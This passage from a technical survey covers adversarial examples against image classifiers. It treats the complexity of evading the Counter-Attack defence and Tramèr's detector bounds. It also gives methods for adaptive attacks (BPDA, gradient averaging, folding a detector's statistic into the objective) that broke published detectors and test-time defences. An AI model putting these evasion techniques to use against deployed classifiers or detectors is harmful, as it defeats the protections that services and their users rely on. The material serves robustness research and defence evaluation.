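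The result also depends on parameters that take few bits to write down. Wurm studied the closely related problem of repair, which is to decide whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet a specification on every input in a region. If the new values come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. If they may be any real numbers within linear constraints, it is in ∃∀ℝ, the class of questions of the form "are there real numbers such that, for all real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold?" This class is not known to lie within the polynomial hierarchy, the sequence of classes that begins with P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ. The class changes because the unknown weights multiply other unknown values. Wurm proved only these upper bounds and conjectures that both versions of the problem are complete for their classes.

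Deployed networks store their weights at finite precision, so the Σ₂ᵖ bound is the relevant one for them. Existing repair tools search over continuous values and then round the results, but Wurm warns that rounding changes the problem being solved.

### Whether the ordering explains broken defences

Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ explains why attackers keep breaking new defences. They note that logical formulas of the form "there is, for all" are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems, and they conjecture that the same holds for robust training.

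Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to how hard training is in practice. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow showed in 2021 that training ReLU networks is ∃ℝ-complete even without a robustness requirement, yet gradient descent still trains useful networks.

Schmidt and colleagues found that adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, as cited in Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). This accuracy was measured with attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so the true figure could be lower. Still, the result suggests that the main difficulty is robustness on new images. Schmidt and colleagues also proved, for an artificial task with Gaussian data, that greater robustness requires more training data however much computation is available.

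Marro and Lombardi list three simpler advantages for the attacker, all of which would exist even if P equalled NP. An attacker can study the model before choosing an attack and can concentrate on one input at a time, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

### How Counter-Attack works

Counter-Attack leaves the trained network unchanged and checks each input when it arrives. For a chosen distance and radius ε, it works like this:

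1. Run the network on the input x to get f(x).
2. Run an exact attack on x.
3. If the attack finds an input in another class within ε of x, flag x. A person or a slower, more robust model can then handle it.
4. Otherwise return f(x).

Counter-Attack is guaranteed to flag every adversarial example within ε of any input, because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker starts with x and submits an x′ within ε of it, with f(x′) ≠ f(x). Then x is also within ε of x′ and has a different class, so x is an adversarial example for x′. The exact attack on x′ must therefore succeed, and Counter-Attack flags x′.

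This is Theorem 4.1, although the printed version states the guarantee for attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" ε, which should read "at most". The theorem holds for every classifier and needs no assumption about P and NP. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot get an adversarial example within ε past the check. The guarantee covers only changes from f(x), so if the network robustly misclassifies x, Counter-Attack returns the wrong class.

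A check that uses one distance also gives some protection against changes measured by another. An L∞ check at radius ε stops every L2 change of length at most ε, because no coordinate can change by more than the L2 length. Conversely, an L2 check at radius ε on inputs with n coordinates stops L∞ changes of up to ε/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and an L2 radius of 1, this limit is about 4.6/255 per value.

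The two-ReLU network from the first section illustrates the defence. Its score is s = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 2·max(0, x₂ − x₁), and it outputs red when s is at least 4. In this example, Counter-Attack checks the L∞ ball of radius 1.

| Input | L∞ distance from (1, 0) | Network's output | Counter-Attack's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | blue | blue |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 | blue | flag |
| (−0.25, 1.25) | 1.25 | red | flag |
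| (2.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | red | flag |
| (−1.25, 2.25) | 2.25 | red | red |
| (3.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | red | red |

The nearest adversarial example, (−0.25, 1.25), no longer works. An attacker has to reach (−1.25, 2.25), where every point within distance 1 is red. But a change of only 0.25 is enough to get the input flagged instead of answered "blue", because red points lie at distance exactly 1 from (0.75, 0.25). An attacker who wants to block a service or overload its human reviewers can therefore use much smaller changes than one who wants a wrong answer.

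### Protection beyond the checked radius

In this example, the defence checks a radius of 1 but stops every attack shorter than 2.25 on (1, 0). The extra protection comes from the distance between (1, 0) and the decision boundary, and a midpoint argument makes this precise.

Suppose the network is locally robust at x with radius ε/2, and Counter-Attack also checks robustness only within ε/2 of the input it receives. An attacker submits x′ at distance at most ε from x. The midpoint m of x and x′ lies within ε/2 of both. Because the network is robust at x, f(m) = f(x). If Counter-Attack doesn't flag x′, the network is also robust at x′, so f(m) = f(x′). Hence f(x′) = f(x), and the attack has failed.

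The same reasoning gives a sharper bound. Let d be the decision boundary distance of x, and let r be the radius that Counter-Attack checks. On the straight line from x to an evading input x′, every point closer to x than d has the class of x, and every point within r of x′ has the class of x′. These two stretches can't overlap, so

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ d + r.

For (1, 0), d is 1.25 and r is 1, which gives exactly the 2.25 in the table.

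If Counter-Attack answers a clean input, then d exceeds r, so any evading input is more than 2r away. A defender who only wants to protect inputs that the system normally answers can therefore check half the radius that Theorem 4.1 would require. However, the smaller radius gives weaker protection to inputs near the boundary. For example, suppose a classifier returns blue below 0 and red from 0 upwards, and the input is x = −0.1. With a radius of 0.5, Counter-Attack flags x but answers "red" at 0.6, which is only 0.7 away from x. With a radius of 1, it flags both.

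The argument needs a point halfway between the two inputs. Real-valued inputs always have one under the L∞ and L2 distances. Digital images have a suitable point under L∞ when ε/2 is a whole number of pixel steps. For example, if two images differ by at most 8/255 at every pixel, some image is within 4/255 of both.

### Why evading a larger radius is Σ₂ᵖ-complete

Let ε′ be the largest change an attacker will accept. Evading Counter-Attack means finding an x′ within ε′ of x that is classified differently from x and is robust at radius ε. No such x′ exists when ε′ is at most ε. Deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when ε′ is above ε (Theorem 4.3).

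The proof again uses a formula with a variables and b variables. After adding unused variables to make the two groups equally large, it stores one of each in every input coordinate:

| Coordinate | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and ¼ | false | false |
| between ¼ and ½ | false | true |
| between ½ and ¾ | true | false |
| between ¾ and 1 | true | true |

The network returns class 1 if the formula is true and class 0 if it is false. It also returns class 1 whenever some coordinate is exactly ½. Any other input that fits no row of the table is in class 0. The attack starts from the centre (½, ..., ½), which is in class 1, and may change each coordinate by up to ½. Counter-Attack checks a radius between ¼ and ½, such as 0.3.

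The attacker needs a class 0 input with only class 0 inputs within 0.3 of it. If any coordinate is within 0.3 of ½, the check can move it to ½ and find class 1. Every coordinate must therefore be below 0.2 or above 0.8, which fixes a value for each a variable. For each coordinate, the check can then reach both quarters on the same side of ½, so it can try every assignment to the b variables but can't change any a variable. The attacker succeeds exactly when some assignment to the a variables makes the formula false for every assignment to the b variables.

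An example with one coordinate shows this. If the formula is "a and b", the input 0 evades the check, because every point from −0.3 to 0.3 is in class 0. If the formula is "a or b", no input evades the check, because it finds class 1 just above ¼ when the attacker chooses 0 and just below 1 when the attacker chooses 1.

On its own, the L∞ proof doesn't show that it is hard to attack an input that Counter-Attack would normally answer. The midpoint bound implies that an attacker must move such an input by more than 0.6 to evade a check of radius 0.3, but the proof allows only 0.5. The proof must therefore start from an input that Counter-Attack flags. Its starting input is flagged because moving one coordinate to ¼ and the others slightly away from ½ gives class 0.

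One extra input closes this gap. For distances other than L∞, Marro and Lombardi use a second network, which also returns class 1 when any coordinate is at most 0 or at least 1, with a check radius between ⅛ and ¼. This network also works for L∞ if the check radius is 0.2 and it has an extra input t that starts at 0. The network returns class 1 whenever t is at most 0.25. Every point within 0.2 of the starting input is then in class 1, so Counter-Attack answers the starting input. An attacker with radius ½ can raise t to 0.5. The check then covers only values of t down to 0.3, so the extra rule has no effect, and the attacker faces the same Σ₂ᵖ-complete question as before.

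Wurm left open how hard it is to decide whether a region contains any input at which a network is locally robust. The first reduction also shows that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for inputs of fixed precision. In the network it constructs, no class 1 input is robust at radius 0.3, because changing one coordinate by at most ¼, and moving any others off ½, always leads to class 0. A region therefore contains a robust input exactly when it contains a robust class 0 input. The reduction doesn't settle Wurm's version, which allows all real inputs, because the steep steps in Marro and Lombardi's networks don't work for all of them.

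Marro and Lombardi expect similar results for some other defences that act when an input arrives. For example, they conjecture, but haven't proved, that their theorem extends to a 2021 method by Chen and colleagues that adapts the model's parameters to each batch of inputs. An attacker has to choose inputs while anticipating how the model will adapt to them, which again puts one optimisation problem inside another.

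### Why the gap cannot be wider

An attacker can guess an input and run the classifier to check whether it assigns the desired class. Attacking any classifier is therefore at most one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than running it. If the classifier runs in polynomial time, the attack problem is in NP. If running it requires answers to NP questions, as with Counter-Attack, the attack problem is in Σ₂ᵖ.

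No classifier can both run in polynomial time and be Σ₂ᵖ-hard to attack unless NP equals Σ₂ᵖ. To put the attacker's problem outside NP, the defender has to accept a classifier that no polynomial-time algorithm can run in the worst case.

This also limits practical versions of Counter-Attack. If PGD with a fixed number of steps replaces the exact attack, the defence runs in polynomial time. We can then treat "flag" as one more class and apply the same argument, so evading the defence is in NP. Replacing the exact attack makes the defence practical to run, but removes the defender's complexity advantage under Theorem 4.3.

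### Heuristic attacks and certificates inside the defence

Without an exact attack, Counter-Attack can still give partial guarantees. The choice of check determines which mistakes are possible.

| Check | Possible mistake | Impossible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | none | both mistakes below |
| Heuristic attack | answering an input at which the network is not robust | flagging an input at which it is robust |
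| Lower bound on the decision boundary distance | flagging an input at which it is robust | answering an input at which it is not robust |

When an attacker submits an adversarial example x′, the original x is always nearby, but a heuristic inner attack such as PGD may miss it. The attacker can look for inputs where this happens.

If the inner attack always overestimated the distance by 10%, the defence could correct for this by flagging every input with a measured distance of at most 1.1ε. This correction is less reliable for submitted inputs than for the ordinary test images in UG100, because an attacker can choose inputs where the estimate is unusually bad.

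A method that computes lower bounds on the distance answers an input only if the bound exceeds ε. This preserves the guarantee of Theorem 4.1 but flags some inputs unnecessarily. A practical system could first run a heuristic attack, flag the input if the attack succeeds, and otherwise try to certify it. To keep the guarantee, it would also have to flag every input it fails to certify.

This version is older than Counter-Attack. Tramèr points out that Wong and Kolter implicitly described such a detector in a 2018 paper on certified classifiers. The detector returns the network's answer when certification succeeds and rejects the input when it fails.

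### What the flags cost

Counter-Attack flags every input at which the network isn't locally robust, even if nobody has tampered with it. If the network is robust at 60% of clean inputs, the defence accepts 60% of them. The network can be robust at an input and still misclassify it, so some accepted inputs may get wrong predictions. The share of clean inputs that are both accepted and correctly classified equals the network's robust accuracy at the checked radius.

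Tramèr attacked one of the best networks available in 2021, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues, at several L∞ radii. The following table uses the share of inputs the classifier still got right at each radius as an estimate of the clean accuracy of an exact Counter-Attack built on it. The true figures could be lower, because a stronger attack might fool the classifier on more inputs.

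| Radius checked | Clean images answered correctly, at most | Largest change stopped, starting from those images |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 85% | 4/255 |
| 4/255 | 79% | 8/255 |
| 10/255 | 59% | 20/255 |
| 13/255 | 44% | 26/255 |

The last column uses the midpoint argument. To stop changes of up to 20/255 for every possible starting image, as in Theorem 4.1, the defence would have to check a radius of 20/255. It could then answer at most 44% of clean images correctly, since robust accuracy can only fall as the radius grows. With a radius of 10/255, it could answer up to 59% correctly and would still protect every image it answers.

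Only a better base network can reduce the number of flags at a given radius, so Marro and Lombardi describe Counter-Attack as a complement to robust training. The defence therefore does not entirely avoid the training problem. It can stop attacks on any network, but if the network has no robustness, it flags every input.

The defender must also run the check on every query, whereas robust training happens once. Even on the small networks in UG100, exact solvers sometimes took hours for one image, although checking a single radius is usually easier than finding the exact distance. A real service would have to set a time limit and flag any input that exceeds it. An attacker could then cause flags by submitting inputs that are slow to verify.

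### Whether another detector could do better

A detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. Tramèr calls a detector robust at a clean input x with radius ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either returns the correct class or rejects the input. Tramèr's Theorem 5 turns any classifier into such a detector by running an exact attack with radius ε/2 on each input. This is Counter-Attack with half the radius, and Tramèr described it two years before Marro and Lombardi's paper. The midpoint argument above is Tramèr's proof. Theorem 5 allows any distance measure, which is too general. If two inputs in different classes are at distance ε and no input lies halfway between them, the detector can accept both.

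Tramèr also proved the reverse. A detector that is robust at radius ε gives a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given an input z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects z, search for an input within ε/2 of z that the detector accepts, and return the class of that input.
3. If there is none, return a random class.

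Suppose the detector is robust at x and an attacker submits a z within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, its answer is correct. If it rejects z, the search must find an accepted input within ε/2 of z, since x is one. That input is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector's answer there is also correct.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a code can detect up to k errors in a message, it can correct up to k/2 errors by choosing the nearest valid message. Here the clean input corresponds to the valid message and the perturbation to the errors.

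The two theorems show that the option to reject at most doubles the radius that a defence can cover. A detector that stopped changes of up to 8/255 on 90% of CIFAR-10 images would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with the 79% in the table. This classifier would be slow, because step 2 is a hard search, but it would need no extra training data. Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier this robust would be a major breakthrough, since researchers know of no way to increase robustness through computation alone. He examined 14 published detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them implied such a breakthrough.

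Certified defences fit the pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, a classifier by Zhang and colleagues had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A separately designed detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The detector had almost the same accuracy at twice the radius, which is about what adding a half-radius check to the classifier would achieve.

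Tramèr's limit doesn't apply to security that rests on computational hardness. His definition counts an accepted adversarial example as a failure even if nobody could find it. A detector could do better against real attackers than the limit suggests if the adversarial examples it accepts were hard to find. Theorem 4.3 proves that finding them is hard in the worst case, but leaves open how hard it is on the networks people use.

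### Evasion by going deeper into another class

An attacker who has crossed the decision boundary can try to evade Counter-Attack by continuing in the same direction. In the two-ReLU network, the gradient path from (1, 0) leads to the red point (2.5, 1.5), which Counter-Attack flags. One unit farther along, the path reaches (3.5, 2.5), which Counter-Attack does not flag. This input is at distance 2.5, about 11% more than the minimum of 2.25 for any evading input, and the attacker found it without any nested search.

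The same approach works whenever the gradient is nearly constant, as it is over short distances on most wide random ReLU networks. Suppose again that a classifier uses the sign of its output and that the gradient changes by at most a fraction r of its length g, with distance measured in L2. To evade a check of radius ε, a gradient step has to cancel the original output, which is at most (1 + r)gd for a decision boundary distance d. It also has to go far enough that a further change of length ε, worth at most (1 + r)gε, cannot undo it. Each unit of the step changes the output by at least (1 − r)g, so the step evades the check once its length is greater than

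(1 + r)/(1 − r) · (d + ε).

No attack can succeed at a distance below d + ε, so the approximation factor is the same as on the undefended network, about 1.22 for r = 0.1. Evading Counter-Attack on these networks therefore requires a larger perturbation but hardly any more computation.

Marro and Lombardi concede that evasion should be easy in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε, but they regard this as an extreme case in which the defender has probably chosen ε badly. Evasion is certainly easy once ε′ is large enough to reach a clean input that the defence assigns to another class, though replacing the whole image is not a useful attack if a person can see it. But on a nearly linear network, ε′ doesn't have to be much larger than ε for evasion to be easy. If d is only slightly above ε, a gradient step evades the check at about 2.5 times ε.

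On less linear networks, the attacker can guess and check. A heuristic search that maximises the margin of another class produces a candidate input, and one run of the exact check shows whether Counter-Attack would accept it. Each attempt takes the attacker as much computation as one query takes the defender. An attacker without a solver can submit candidates to the live system, where a failed attempt only produces a flag. Σ₂ᵖ-hardness adds practical protection only if such searches rarely find an input that Counter-Attack accepts. Marro and Lombardi didn't test this, since their experiments include no attempt to evade the defence.

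## Defences that measure or raise the cost of an attack in practice

Several defences measure or increase the effort an attack takes, without any proof that evading them is hard. Some run an ordinary heuristic attack on each incoming input and flag the input if the attack succeeds too easily, much like Counter-Attack with a heuristic inner attack. Others change the network so that gradient attacks no longer find its adversarial examples, even though they still exist. Both kinds did well against standard attacks, but they need to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

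### Detecting an attack with a second attack

The Carlini–Wagner attack makes the perturbation as small as it can, so its result lies just across the decision boundary. A second attack on that result needs only a tiny step to cross back. Rottmann, Peyron and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, used the length of this step as a test:

1. Run the Carlini–Wagner attack on the incoming image x to get x′.
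2. Measure the distance ‖x′ − x‖.
3. Flag x if the distance is below a threshold t.

They chose t by comparing clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with the L2 distance, the test flagged 4,817 of 5,000 attacked images (96.3%) and 208 of 5,000 clean ones (4.2%). The second attack returned 4,997 of the attacked images to their original class. If attacks are rare, for example one image in 1,000, the test flags about 43 clean images for every attack it catches.

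The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random attacked image gets a lower distance than a random clean one. It was 99.1% in this experiment. With the best combinations of distance measures, it reached 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.7% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

Rottmann and colleagues also outline a proof that the AUROC approaches 100% as the first attack runs longer. Suppose the first attack is converging to a boundary point x*, and its current result is between ε/2 and ε away from x*. If the second attack starts there and takes small enough steps, it never goes farther than 3ε from x*. It therefore ends at most 4ε from its starting point, which is at most eight times the starting point's distance from x*. That distance shrinks to zero as the first attack converges, while clean images stay some way from the boundary. The argument only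 covers an attacker who keeps shrinking the perturbation, which there is no reason to do once the change is invisible.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, counted the iterations a second attack needs instead of measuring how far it must move the input. They first estimated distances with an existing method, CLEVER, but it took 1,150 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. Counting iterations is much faster. On ImageNet, an iterative gradient attack succeeded on adversarial images after an average of one query to the network, and on clean images after an average of four.

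Their simpler detector needs only clean images to set its threshold. If the second attack takes a iterations on an input, the detector computes

z = (a − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the count over 1,000 clean images. It flags the input if z is below −1.28, which flags about 10% of clean images. Another version compares the count with those of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images and goes with the majority of the 100 closest. With four different attacks combined, it classified 99.4% of inputs correctly on MNIST, 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on ImageNet.

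The method did worst on adversarial examples from a one-step gradient attack, which does not minimise the distance. On one CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for these was 71% at best, compared with more than 99% for Carlini–Wagner examples.

### Flagging inputs that are too hard to attack

An attacker can evade these detectors by moving farther past the boundary. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to catch that move as well. They start from two properties of natural images. Random noise rarely changes their class, yet a gradient attack can push them into almost any other class in a few steps. The detector measures three numbers:

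- how much the class probabilities change when it adds random noise to the image;
- how many gradient steps a targeted attack needs to reach a randomly chosen class;
- how many steps an untargeted attack needs to leave the current class.

The detector flags the image if any of these measurements is too large. An adversarial example close to the boundary fails the noise test, and one deep inside the wrong class takes too many steps to attack. The detector therefore flags inputs that are unusually hard to attack, unlike Zhao and colleagues' method, which flags unusually easy ones.

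Yu and colleagues' detector caught at least 97.6% of adversarial images on ImageNet while flagging 5% of clean ones. The attackers in this test knew the network but not the detector, and had an L∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Yu and colleagues then attacked the detector themselves, with a budget of 0.1, which often causes visible distortion. In the worst case on ImageNet, it caught 49% of adversarial images while flagging 20% of clean ones, or 26% while flagging 10%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 37% and 19% in the worst case at the same two rates. Flagging images at random would catch 20% and 10%.

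### Adding the detector's statistic to the attack

Every detector of this kind computes some statistic and compares it with a threshold. An attacker who knows the statistic can include it in the objective:

maximise (score for the wrong class) − λ · (amount by which the statistic fails the test).

The weight λ sets how much evading the detector counts in the attack's objective. The attack then searches for an input that the network misclassifies and the detector does not flag.

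Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this to a detector by Roth and colleagues. That detector adds random noise to an input and flags it if another class gains too much on the predicted one. Write z_y for the network's raw score for the predicted class y and z_i for its score for another class i. The statistic is a sum of two parts:

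(average of z_i − z_y after adding noise) + (z_y − z_i without noise).

The first part is large if the input is so close to the boundary that noise often changes its class. The second is large if the network is unusually confident. The detector catches Carlini–Wagner examples because of the first part and PGD examples because of the second. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

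To keep both parts normal, Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's scores match it. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the attacked images. A version of the detector with ten noise sources caught 10%, because it needs looser thresholds to avoid flagging more clean images. When they also averaged the attack's objective over random noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags clean images. They expect this attack to work less well on adversarially trained networks, where it is hard to match another image's scores.

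Tramèr and colleagues also re-examined the detector by Yu and colleagues. Its designers had tested it with an attack that added four terms together, one to fool the classifier and three to pass the tests. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient steps could satisfy all four at once, and suspected that the first would dominate. They also found that the released PGD code left out the sign operation that normally fixes the size of each step under L∞. At a radius of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and more than 32% with another. The two usually differ by a few percentage points, so the gap suggested a problem with the attack. The 49% detection rate therefore partly reflected a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented the detector with an attack built for it.

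Rottmann and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade their detector, but their threshold suggests that evasion would take little extra perturbation. The threshold for the L2 distance is 0.0089. Even if that is a squared distance, the distance itself is only 0.094, or about 0.4/255 per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, so an attacker who has just crossed the boundary usually has plenty of room to move further past it. Raising the threshold would make evasion harder but would also flag more clean images.

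Zhao and colleagues called an attack with the iteration count in its objective "infeasible if not impossible", because the count has no gradient and an attack without gradients would have to run the detector's attack inside every iteration. Their own measurements make the second reason look weak. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based detector that used the fewest queries needed 6 for an adversarial image and 33 for a clean one, so running it at each of 1,000 iterations would take at most some tens of thousands of queries. An attacker can also get around the missing gradient by replacing the count with something smooth that rises along with it, such as the lead of the wrong class over all others.

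They did test a version of this, by requiring the Carlini–Wagner attack to reach a given lead κ.

| Data and κ | Iterations to attack the result | L2 size of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, κ = 0 | 1.0 | 1.71 |
| MNIST, κ = 8 | 42.6 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 0 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 6 | 24.5 | 0.82 |

On MNIST, increasing the perturbation by 48% raised the iteration count 42-fold. That was still too little to evade the detector, which caught every adversarial example up to κ = 15 and 97% of them at κ = 20. However, the experiment stopped at κ = 20, and the attacker could have used a much larger perturbation. In the example Zhao and colleagues show, the perturbation at κ = 20 was about twice as large as at κ = 0, so probably around 3.4, and the budget was 8.4. They propose a second detector to catch such large changes, and it flagged all the examples at κ = 20.

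Their most convincing result is for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 1.6. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at κ = 0 without the detector, and never more than 3% of the time with it. Adversarial training has already moved the decision boundary away from the input, so an attacker who crosses it has little budget left to go deeper. But the result comes from a single type of attack.

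### Hiding the gradient

Gradient attacks normally work because the network is nearly linear over short distances. A defence can disrupt this near-linearity without moving the decision boundary. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described the effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

Rounding is the simplest example. If we round both inputs of the two-ReLU network from the first section to the nearest multiple of 0.5 (with ties going up) before computing the score, the output becomes constant on small squares. Its gradient there is zero, so PGD never leaves (1, 0), even though the distance to the decision boundary is still 1.25.

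The standard way around this is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but when computing the gradient, replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth function. For rounding, the obvious replacement is the identity function. The gradient at (1, 0) is then (1, 1) again, and the path reaches a red point at (2.25, 1.25), which rounds to (2.5, 1.5). This point is at distance 1.25 from (1, 0). Without rounding, the same path had to go to distance 1.5, so here the defence made the simple attack slightly more effective.

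Saturated outputs cause a similar problem. With two classes, the usual training loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the lead of the correct class. Its slope is about e^(−m), or 2 × 10⁻⁹ at m = 20. Multiplying the network's final scores by 10 changes no classification, but it raises m to 200 and shrinks the slope to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An attacker can avoid this problem by using m itself as the loss. Tramèr and colleagues found one defence whose code took the logarithm of an exponential at the end. This has no mathematical effect, but it made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it was enough to break the defence.

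Randomness changes the network from one run to the next, which makes each gradient unreliable. The attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradients of many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) attributed the strength of their defence to its non-differentiable steps and randomness. According to Tramèr and colleagues, adaptive attacks later broke that defence.

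A later defence, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. BPDA alone left it with 35% accuracy at a radius of 8/255. Averaging 40 gradients at each step reduced that to 15%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, whereas adversarial training without ME-Net gives more than 40%. That version had been trained on examples from an attack that was too weak.

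Randomness can help an attacker. One randomised classifier that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could get a wrong answer by submitting the same image 10 or 20 times.

The most deliberate attempt to hide gradients is k-winners-take-all, which replaces each layer's ReLUs with a function that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are largest and make the output jump. Gradients measure the slope between jumps but miss the jumps themselves. Its designers reported 13.1% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 for a normally trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. At each step of their attack, Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the input to smooth out the jumps and estimate the overall slope. After 100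 steps, the attack had reduced the accuracies to 0% and 0.16%.

### Defences that compute more at test time

Some defences run an optimisation on each input, either to remove a possible perturbation or to adjust the network before it classifies the input. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of these defences on CIFAR-10 and compared each with its static model, the same network without the optimisation. The perturbation radius was 8/255, except for Chen and colleagues' defence, where it was 2/255.

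| Lead designer | Computation per input, relative to static model | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy in the new test | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Qian | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Alfarra | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hwang | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Wu | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Chen | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Yoon | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
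| Mao | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Shi | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Every defence's claimed robust accuracy was too high, by 5 to 52 percentage points. Four defences made an already robust network less robust. Only Yoon's defence improved much on its static model, and its accuracy is still far below that of a good static network. The new figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

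Kang and colleagues overestimated the robustness of their defence because most of their test images were unperturbed. They attacked the static model with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and tested the defended model on the resulting images. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it often failed because the static model was robust. When Croce and colleagues used a variant of PGD that always returns a perturbed image, the defended model's accuracy on 1,000 images fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

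### How much the attacker's cost rose

Defenders reply that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Yu and colleagues accept that their detector is not impervious, but argue that it "raises the bar for any potential adversary" because each test an input must pass makes the others harder to pass. Their ImageNet results support this, as their PGD attack could satisfy either the noise test or the targeted step count, but not both at once. When the attack took small steps, the noise test alone caught 59% of the resulting images and the targeted step count 21%. With large steps, the figures were 7% and 72%.

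The successful attacks give an idea of how much the extra conditions add to the attacker's bill.

| Defence | What the attacker did | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | attacked the static model with five losses | about 500, none of them through the defence |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | attacked each of the nine wrong classes in turn | about 900 |
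| ME-Net | averaged over the randomness | 40 times as many as before |
| k-winners-take-all | averaged over 20,000 nearby points | 2 million |

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the detectors in the second row to resist attack. At a 5% false-positive rate, their attack reduced accuracy from 55% to 37% for one version and from 30% to 11% for another.

The successful attack on k-winners-take-all took about 50,000 times as many gradient computations as its designers' evaluation, which used at most 40 steps, while the defender's computation hardly changed. If a graphics card computes 5,000 gradients a second for a network of this size, the attack takes about seven minutes per image. That would matter to someone altering millions of images, but not to someone altering one. The figure may also overstate the computation needed, since Tramèr and colleagues were looking for an attack that worked,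 not the most efficient one.

Test-time defences don't achieve even this kind of gap. Suppose a defence multiplies the computation per input by D, and an attack runs the whole defence at each of S steps. The attacker's work rises from about S to S · D runs of the static model, and the defender's rises from 1 to D, so the ratio stays the same. With D = 518, a 100-step attack takes about as much computation as 52,000 runs of the static model, but the defender must do the equivalent of 518 runs on every input. The detector by Yu and colleagues has the same problem, since it takes about five seconds to check a clean image.

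Attackers need skill and time as well as computation. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they chose, but no single strategy worked on all of them, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. For each defence, someone had to read the paper and the code, work out which part mattered and choose a suitable objective. That work may well deter casual attackers. But it is done once per defence rather than for each image, and others can reuse the attack code if it is public, as theirs is.
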